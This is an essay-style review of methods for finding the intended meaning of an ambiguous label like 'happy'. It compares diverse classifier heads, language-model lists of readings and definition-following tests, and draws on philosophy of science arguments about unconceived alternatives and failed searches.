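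Once a user has asked for a list, making the output more random adds little. Chen and colleagues varied the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, on the hardest trait puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered 46% at a low temperature and 50% at a high one, a smaller difference than the variation between puzzles. Tripling the number of proposals changed recovery by +1.8 points for Claude Opus 4, −1.4 for GPT-4o and −9.9 for Gemini. (A longer run can't lose answers it has already found, so the drops must reflect differences between runs.)

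Asking separately for formulas of each length had larger effects, raising recovery for four models and lowering it for three. Grok-4 found 17% of the long formulas, up from none, while DeepSeek-R1's overall recovery dropped from 25.6% to 6.4%. Chen and colleagues used the answer key to divide the proposals among the lengths according to how many valid answers each length had. A user asking about "happy" has no answer key, and no obvious scale like length for dividing up the request.

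Telling a model to vary its guesses can reduce coverage. *Factorized Hypothesis Search for Evidence-to-Taxonomy Retrieval* (2026) used a language model to match facts from tables to concepts in a classification scheme. A single guess led to the right concept for 62.9% of the facts, and four ordinary guesses did so for 73.5%. Telling the model to vary its four guesses gave 66.4%, and directing each guess to a different aspect gave 68.2%. The varied guesses overlapped less, but each was less likely to be right.

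Longer lists have a similar drawback. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) tested how well models recover the set of answers to an ambiguous question as the number of candidate clarifications rises from one to six. On one collection of questions, more candidates raised the GPT models' scores and lowered the Qwen models' scores. On another, they lowered every model's score except GPT-5.5's, which barely changed.

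### Whether different models give different lists

Combining answers from several models helps only if the answers differ. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported surprisingly little variation in answers to open-ended requests, whether they came from different models or from one model asked repeatedly. In its best-known example, a prompt for a metaphor about time, the answers supposedly formed two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

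Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the exercise with 750 answers from 15 models and found a different pattern. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, but there were also sculptors, pickpockets, weavers, fires, glaciers and many rarer comparisons. They also objected to the original work's measure of sameness, which counted two answers as convergent if their similarity score passed a certain threshold. Between 20% and 32% of pairs that expressed different ideas in response to the same prompt also passed it.

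The bound describes a distribution with one favourite and a long tail of rarer answers. The river made up 85% of the answers that committed to a single metaphor. At that rate, 20 independent answers would contain at most 1 + 20 × 0.15 = 4 different metaphors on average.

Most of the rare comparisons came from answers that listed several metaphors. About one answer in six did this, and 26 of the 37 comparisons appeared only in such lists. Five models produced most of the lists, so differences between models may explain part of the result. Still, asking for many readings in one answer may recover more of them than asking for one reading many times. Rewording the prompt to demand originality helped less. It cut the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of classifiable answers but didn't significantly raise the number of ideas.

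Changing the language may not help, since *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found sameness in 23 models across 13 languages. Repetition also affects more technical lists. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects* (2026), 240 model-written hypotheses about machine-learning experiments contained 93 distinct claims.

None of this shows that people would do better. People have compared time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that nobody has measured how much people's answers to the same prompts vary. They tried to collect human answers, but suspected that most of the submissions came from language models.

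### Proposing readings and testing them on data

A language model can also look at the data before it proposes anything. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) tests this on 15 large artificial tables, each with an outcome such as whether a customer leaves. The tables contain 351 built-in effects, such as a rise in departures among customers who haven't bought anything for 47 days. The program receives each table and the name of its outcome, but no hint about how many effects there are or which columns matter.

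Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered 33% of the effects without running any code, and 18% of its proposals were correct. The same model in Claude Code, where it could analyse the table, recovered 39%. The best system, HypAgent, recovered 51%, and 47% of its proposals were correct. HypAgent prompts the model for candidate effects, checks them quickly on a sample, refines the most promising one on the full table, and then subtracts what that effect explains before searching again. Without the subtraction, recovery fell by 12 percentage points and duplicates rose by 69%.

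These figures may slightly overstate the models' performance, because Claude Opus 4.8 suggested the effects that the researchers planted. A Claude model may come up with those effects more easily than effects from other sources.

HypAgent missed 172 effects. In only 53 of these cases did it fail to identify a relevant column. In the other 119, it found the right column but got the form or size of the effect wrong. The answer "preference satisfaction" is about as specific as a column name, since it still covers several readings.

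Subtraction would not separate the readings of a label when they are completely correlated. The planted effects each explain a different part of the outcome, so removing one leaves something for the next to explain. In HappyFaces, the printed word explains every label, so subtracting it leaves nothing for the smile to explain. The labelled data can be used to rule out a proposed reading that doesn't fit, but not to find a second reading once the first explains every label. Further readings have to come from the model's general knowledge or from the unlabelled images.

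### From a stated reading to a classifier

The simplest way to turn a stated reading into a classifier is to give a language model the definition and one case at a time, and ask for a label. This works only if the model follows the definition on cases where the readings disagree.

Older models could often define a concept they couldn't apply. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time, but they misclassified about 27% of the examples for concepts they had defined correctly. Guessing would misclassify 50%.

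A model's usual understanding of a word can also override the definition in the prompt. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped definitions among labels, so the label "rally" might come with the definition of a march. On news reports about protests, the small model Mistral-7B kept the familiar meaning in 56% of cases and followed the new definition in 11%. In a smaller test, the larger Llama 3.3 70B followed the new definition more often, in 24.5% of cases, but still kept the familiar meaning in 57%. Further training on human-labelled examples strengthened the familiar meanings. Adding examples to the prompt that matched the new definitions helped considerably.

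Swapped labels are an extreme test, and models can adopt strange definitions in easier settings. *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following* (2026) found that telling models that one word now meant another raised the probability of the newly correct word in simple sentence completions from 0% to 59%. But the tendency to revert to familiar meanings still matters for "happy". Carl, the cheerful man whose family and business partner deceive him, is not happy on the satisfied-preference reading, and a model that reverts to ordinary usage would label him happy. Calling the readings "A" and "B" in the prompt might reduce this tendency.

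A model's stated confidence does not indicate whether a label has other readings. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) had nine older models label online comments as toxic or not. Adding definitions or examples to the prompt corrected only 34.8% of the errors that the models made without them. When given definitions from other datasets, the models labeled fewer comments toxic under narrow definitions and usually more under broad ones. Their average confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whichever definition they received.

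The most recent evidence is more encouraging. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, compared rival definitions of six disputed concepts, using Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models. They measured how many labels changed when they swapped one published definition for another, and how many changed when they only reworded a definition. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5 were:

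| Concept | Labels changed by another definition | Labels changed by rewording |
|---|---|---|
| Protest | 47.1% | 12.0% |
| Assassination | 48.6% | 12.1% |
| Terrorism | 38.8% | 13.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 21.0% | 11.8% |
| Hate speech | 2.9% | 1.4% |
| Fake news | 61.0% | 22.2% |

In one case, about a dozen people protested outside a school. One definition of protest requires three participants and another requires 50. All three models counted the event under the first definition, rejected it under the second, and cited the minimum of 50 as the reason. Stated readings can therefore become classifiers that really differ. (The figure for fake news is less meaningful. The texts were single sentences without the facts that some definitions require, and Claude Sonnet 5 mostly gave every text in a batch the same label.)

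Mamaev and colleagues didn't check whether the labels were correct, but one of their comparisons allows a partial check. Their stricter definition of assassination was the looser one plus a requirement that the victim die, so every text that meets the stricter definition also meets the looser one. Of the texts the models counted under the stricter definition, they also counted 90% to 96% under the looser one, so their labels were inconsistent for the other 4% to 10%. If two readings of "happy" conflict in only 1% of cases, errors at that rate could easily hide the difference.

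Even a model that follows a definition perfectly can miss the intended reading if the definition is incomplete. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) treats model failures, distinctions missing from the written instructions, and errors in the reference labels as separate problems. *What is a protest anyway?* (2025) simulates missing instructions. If the definition of a protest omits the clause that excludes violent events, people and models both count them as protests, so comparing their labels doesn't reveal the omission.

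Professional content moderators deal with such gaps by looking at borderline cases. *Agile Deliberation* (2025) studied 20 of their definitions and found that moderators typically write a first version, then search for images near the boundary and revise the wording. For "satisfied preference", the monk who has never seen life outside the monastery would be a borderline case.

A better definition can't supply facts that the input lacks. Mamaev and colleagues let the models answer that a text didn't contain enough information, and for protests the models gave that answer in 9% to 63% of cases, depending on the model and the definition. If the input were a portrait of the deceived businessman, "not enough information" would be the right answer for satisfied preference, however precisely someone had defined it.

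### Familiar readings and unwritten ones

The case for language models is strongest for readings that people have already put into words. People have written at length about felt pleasure, satisfied preference, life satisfaction and mood, and a model can list all four in one answer. In the collage experiment, by contrast, researchers needed 32 networks to find four pictures that they had planted. If a user would recognise the intended reading on sight, someone has probably written about something close to it.

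The opposing view is that the models mostly repeat common readings. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026) describes prompting for hypotheses as drawing from a distribution the model learned in training, and Chen and colleagues treat it the same way. If so, a reading that few people have written about would have a low probability, and repeated requests would mostly return the well-known ones. The results on metaphors and repeated hypotheses fit this description.

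The two views can both be right, because the readings most people care about are mostly familiar. A user who means felt pleasure will probably find that reading on the list. Someone who uses "happy" in an unusual way, or who has to judge whether it applies to a being that earlier writers never considered, has less reason to expect their reading to be listed.

The wording of the request also affects which readings a language model lists. A model asked what "happy" means is unlikely to list "has the word HAPPY printed on it" or "is what the annotator would call happy", since neither is a meaning of the word. Yet both fit the labels in HappyFaces, and a classifier trained on those images could learn either. To get these readings, the user has to show the language model the images and ask what a classifier might learn from them.

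## Whether an incomplete set of readings is good enough

Trained heads and language models can both leave out readings of "happy", and nobody can check that a list of readings is complete. How much the gaps matter depends on what the list is for. Most of the research aims to let a person choose the intended reading from it, and a short argument suggests that for "happy" this choice will usually go wrong:

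1. A person can select only a reading that is in the set.
2. The set is small and leans towards simple readings.
3. The intended reading of "happy" is not simple.
4. So the person will probably settle on a wrong reading.

Benoit and colleagues rely on the first premise when they call training the heads the most critical stage. If none of the heads has learned the intended reading, no method of choosing between them can recover it. The tests with planted cues support the second premise. A person who settles on a wrong reading may also have no reason to suspect that it is wrong.

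There are reasonable objections to all three premises.

### Combining heads

Combining several heads might produce a reading that no single head has learned. Teney and colleagues suggest training a "basis" of elementary models and searching for the best combination. Daniels and colleagues also say the intended concept may be a function of several heads, and they expect a basis of distinct concepts to help. Neither group included such a search in its experiments.

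Suppose sincere smiles narrow the eyes, forced ones don't, and everyone labelled happy has both a smile and narrowed eyes. One head might classify people by the mouth and another by the eyes. The first would mislabel forced smiles as happy, and the second would do the same to people squinting in the sun. A rule that requires both signs would avoid both mistakes, even though neither head learned that rule.

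But no combination of heads can separate two pictures that every head labels the same way. If the heads detect only the smile and the printed word, a sincere smile and a forced one with the same caption will always get the same label. Disagreement training also requires each head to fit the labels by itself, which excludes some heads that would be useful in combination. For example, the rule "feels good and is not deceived" could combine a head for "feels good" with one for "not deceived". If nobody in the labelled data is deceived, the second head would label the miserable people happy too, so training would never produce it.

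Simply adding up the heads' scores gives mixed results. Teney and colleagues did this with 64 models trained under their gradient penalty. On photographs of activities, the combined models reached 66.1%, compared with 63.1% for a combination of independently trained models. PACS is a collection of pictures in four styles, and networks learn from three styles and classify the fourth. The combined models averaged 82.5% on PACS, slightly below the 82.9% of a typical single model and well below the 84.2% of the best one. Teney and colleagues stress that the gain on the activity photographs is not universal.

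Armstrong suggested on AXRP that an AI system with several readings as its possible goals could mix them cautiously instead of choosing one, for example by adding the logarithms of their scores. Suppose the two readings are felt pleasure and satisfied preference, and three outcomes score 9 and 1, 4 and 4, and 1 and 9 on them. Adding the scores gives 10, 8 and 10, which favours a lopsided outcome. Adding their natural logarithms gives about 2.2, 2.8 and 2.2, which favours the balanced one.

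Filan objected that two readings can be exact opposites in a new situation, so that no outcome is good under both. Armstrong agreed that the mixture fails for strictly opposed values, and called it a placeholder rather than a full method. A simpler problem with an incomplete set is that a missing reading gets no weight. If the mixture contains only smiling and felt pleasure, a life in the experience machine will score well, no matter how much the person wanted a real life.

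### Asking again after each answer

The argument considers a single set of heads, but an engineer can train new ones after each answer. Suppose the first set for HappyFaces contains a word head and a smile head. A person sees a smiling face marked SAD and answers "happy". This rules out the word head and leaves the smile head. The engineer adds the picture to the labelled data, with enough weight that the network can't memorise it as an exception, and trains again. The first head will now probably sort by the smile, and the second can learn a new reading.

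The next reading may be a disappointing one that calls a face happy if it has either a smile or the word HAPPY. Four rules based on smile and word fitted the original labels: smile alone, word alone, both, and either. The answer ruled out the second and third, but not the last. A second head is likely to learn that rule because it reuses two features the network learns easily. Ruling it out takes another answer, "not happy" for an unsmiling face marked HAPPY. The labelled data then include all four combinations of smile and word, so any further reading has to use some other feature.

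If nine surface rules are easier to learn than felt pleasure, this process might take about nine answers, and as many training runs, to reach felt pleasure. That many runs is practical, so repetition is the best reply to the first premise.

Repetition gives no signal for when to stop. Suppose that in the fifth round the heads disagree only about dark photographs, and every answer favours the smile. The person would see the same thing whether the smile was the intended reading or training had not yet produced a better one.

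### Choosing data that bring out harder readings

The bias towards simple readings depends partly on the unlabelled data, which engineers can choose. Benoit and colleagues suggest collecting data with a mix rate that suits the method. An engineer could go further and choose pictures on which the simple rival readings agree. If every smiling face in the unlabelled data carries the word HAPPY and every other face carries SAD, the word and the smile count as one reading and take up one head. If some of the smiles are forced, a second head could then differ from the first by separating forced smiles from sincere ones. In text, an engineer could write stories about people who are cheerful but deceived.

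This works only for rival readings that someone has thought of. Collecting data from many settings, such as films, hospitals and ceremonies, might reveal conflicts that nobody expected, but it also gives the heads more irrelevant differences to disagree about.

Benoit and colleagues also suggest giving each head a different network design and pretraining. Networks differ in what they learn easily, so the set of readings would depend less on the biases of any one network. The researchers didn't test this, and it would help little if every network learned printed words more easily than feelings.

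### Whether the intended reading is hard to learn

Teney and colleagues give a general reason to expect the intended reading to be complex. A more complex task has more accidental patterns that are simpler than the task itself. Judging whether someone is happy is a complex task, so the intended reading should have many simpler rivals.

Daniels and colleagues assume the opposing view, that human concepts are natural categories many learners would find. Armstrong's example of legal equality offers some support. People's feelings about fairness are inconsistent and change with how someone tells a story. Yet societies developed a concept of legal equality from those feelings, and it takes far less information to state than the feelings do. Perhaps people's scattered judgements about happiness could also yield a simpler concept.

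But Armstrong added that legal equality left out some feelings about fairness, and that starting again from the same feelings might produce a different concept. Several compact concepts could likewise replace happiness. Felt pleasure, satisfied preference, life satisfaction, mood and a smile all seem fairly natural readings. Naturalness would help a learner avoid gerrymandered rules, but it wouldn't put the intended reading ahead of its natural rivals. The intended reading would be left out if there were enough easier rivals to fill the set.

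### Theories that nobody had thought of

Scientists face a similar problem, because they can test only the theories they have thought of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes John Stuart Mill, who wrote in the nineteenth century that two conflicting hypotheses sometimes explain all the known facts. He thought there were probably a thousand more that "our minds are unfitted to conceive".

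The physicist Pierre Duhem applied the point to experiments meant to decide between two theories. In geometry, refuting one of two contradictory theorems proves the other. But an experiment that shows light is not a stream of particles doesn't prove that it is a wave, because it could be something else. Likewise, the answer "happy" for the smiling face marked SAD refutes the printed-word reading but doesn't prove the smile reading.

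The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues from the history of science that today's theories probably have rivals nobody has conceived. As mechanics passed from Aristotle to Descartes, Newton and the present, the evidence available at each stage also supported later theories that nobody had yet thought of. Such rivals only have to fit the evidence collected so far, and their predictions may differ in cases nobody has tested. Similarly, the smile and felt pleasure fit the same labels until someone adds an example of a forced smile.

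Some philosophers give unknown rivals little weight. In 1993, before Stanford published his argument, Philip Kitcher asked critics who worried that a theory might have rivals making exactly the same predictions to produce one first, so that scientists could judge whether it was serious. Ruhmkorff argues that Stanford has not shown that current theories are likely to have plausible unconceived rivals. Both positions are reasonable for a mature science but weaker for trained classifiers. Researchers can plant a reading in a classifier and watch a method miss it, so they don't have to rely on history for evidence that readings get missed. Philosophers have also already named several serious rivals for "happy".

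Bas van Fraassen raised a related objection to inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a theory because it explains the evidence better than its available competitors. Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) write in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that scientists choose among the explanations they have come up with. Even if the best of all possible explanations were usually true, the best one scientists have come up with might not be, because all of theirs could belong to a "bad lot".

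In *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, Davey (2024) answers that the objection defeats only poorly formulated versions of the inference. In his version, scientists must first have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations, so they can use it only late in an inquiry. The equivalent for "happy" would be to try several networks, several sources of unlabelled data and a language model's list of readings before choosing one. This is good advice, but a hard-to-learn reading could still be missing, because it is not easily available.

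### When a failed search counts as evidence

Suppose many rounds of training turn up no serious rival to the smile reading. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, prove that failing to find alternatives to a theory can support it. If a theory has few alternatives, a search for them is more likely to fail, and the theory is more likely to be adequate, meaning consistent with past and future observations. Under mild assumptions, a failed search therefore makes the theory more likely to be adequate. This holds even for someone who suspects there are infinitely many alternatives, as long as they aren't certain of it.

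The support may be small, because the same failure also suggests that the problem is too hard for the people searching. Some invented numbers show how this could work for the smile reading:

- There is a 10% chance that the smile has no serious rivals, in which case it is the intended reading and the search is sure to fail.
- Otherwise it has rivals, and the chance that it is the intended reading is 10%.
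- There is a 50% chance that the method is weak. If rivals exist, a weak method misses them 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time.

Before the search, the smile has a 19% chance of being the intended reading. The chance that the search fails is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. After a failure, the smile's chance is

(0.1 + 0.45 × 0.1) / 0.55 ≈ 26%

while the chance that the method is weak rises from 50% to about 83%. For someone who already knows that serious rivals exist, the failure gives the smile no support at all. Its chance stays at 10%, and the chance that the method is weak rises to 90%.

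The proof assumes that the difficulty of a problem is independent of the number of alternatives. This is doubtful for labels if complex tasks have a greater number of simple rivals, as Teney and colleagues believe. *A note on "The no alternatives argument"* (2014) proves a more general version without that assumption.

How much a failed search should count also depends on how many alternatives one expected beforehand. Vasudev Menon (2019), in *On the viability of the No Alternatives Argument*, objected that a failed search gives a theory significant support only if those expectations are tuned implausibly. Dawid (2021), in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?*, replied that such expectations are plausible in a successful research field. Dawid and colleagues had earlier suggested basing them on the record of similar theories. For "happy", that would require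 a record of finding the intended readings of similar labels, but most successes so far involve birds, digits and celebrities.

### Estimating what was missed

Someone who repeats the training many times can count how often each reading appears. Suppose that 50 independent runs produce the printed word 30 times, the smile 14 times, the either-or rule 5 times and a bright background once. The Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, depends on the readings that appeared exactly once:

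unseen share ≈ readings seen once / number of runs = 1/50 = 2%

To see why, we can compare each run's reading with those of the other 49. Only the run that found the bright background produced a reading that no other run did, so the next run should produce a new reading about one time in 50.

The 2% is the chance that another run will produce a new reading, not the share of readings that are missing. That chance could come from one unseen reading or from 200, each with a 0.01% chance of appearing. In the second case, the four known readings would be less than 2% of the total. The estimate is also rough, because it rests on a single run.

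A reading that the method can never produce doesn't affect the estimate. If the network can't detect felt pleasure, the counts will be 30, 14, 5 and 1 whether or not felt pleasure fits the labels. The estimate would be 0% for the 32 ordinarily trained networks that all relied on the handwritten digit in the collages, although three other planted readings also fitted the labels.

### Uses that survive the gaps

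One rival reading is enough to show that a case is ambiguous. If two heads fit the labelled data but disagree about a photograph, the labels don't determine how to classify it. Finding more readings can't change that, although it may reveal more ambiguous photographs. A program can send such cases to a person, and Daniels and colleagues suggest using the whole set of heads to improve estimates of uncertainty. Some of the cases flagged will be false alarms, because heads can disagree over irrelevant features such as darkness.

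A second head can also reveal what the first one relies on. In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated an old and probably untrue story about a military tank detector that had learned to detect the weather instead of tanks. They trained a classifier on photos of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days, and it sorted them by brightness. Their method then used less biased unlabelled images to find a second reading. A person could tell that the second reading tracked tanks from just the two images on which the readings disagreed most. The post shows example images but gives no accuracy figures.

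Choosing from a partial set can also improve on ordinary training, even if the chosen reading isn't exactly the intended one. Teney and colleagues picked the best of 64 models using art paintings from PACS, then tested it on detecting horses and people in a different collection. The chosen model scored 79.7 on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, compared with 74.6 for a model picked the same way from 64 independently trained ones.

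However, the heads can all agree and still be wrong. Suppose an image shows an actor with a forced smile and the caption HAPPY. A smile head and a word head would both label it "happy", but if "happy" means felt pleasure, both may be wrong. Agreement guarantees a correct answer only if one of the heads has the intended reading, and an incomplete set may not include it.

A person can test the agreement by labelling a random sample of the cases on which the heads agree. The usual way of choosing a head skips these cases because it uses labels only where the heads disagree. If the shared answer is right on all n sampled cases, its error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so 300 labels without an error put it below about 1%. This check needs no list of readings, but its result applies only to cases like those sampled, and it catches only errors that the labeller can see. For example,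 labellers who see only a portrait of the deceived businessman will call him happy, just as the heads do, even if the intended reading is satisfied preference.
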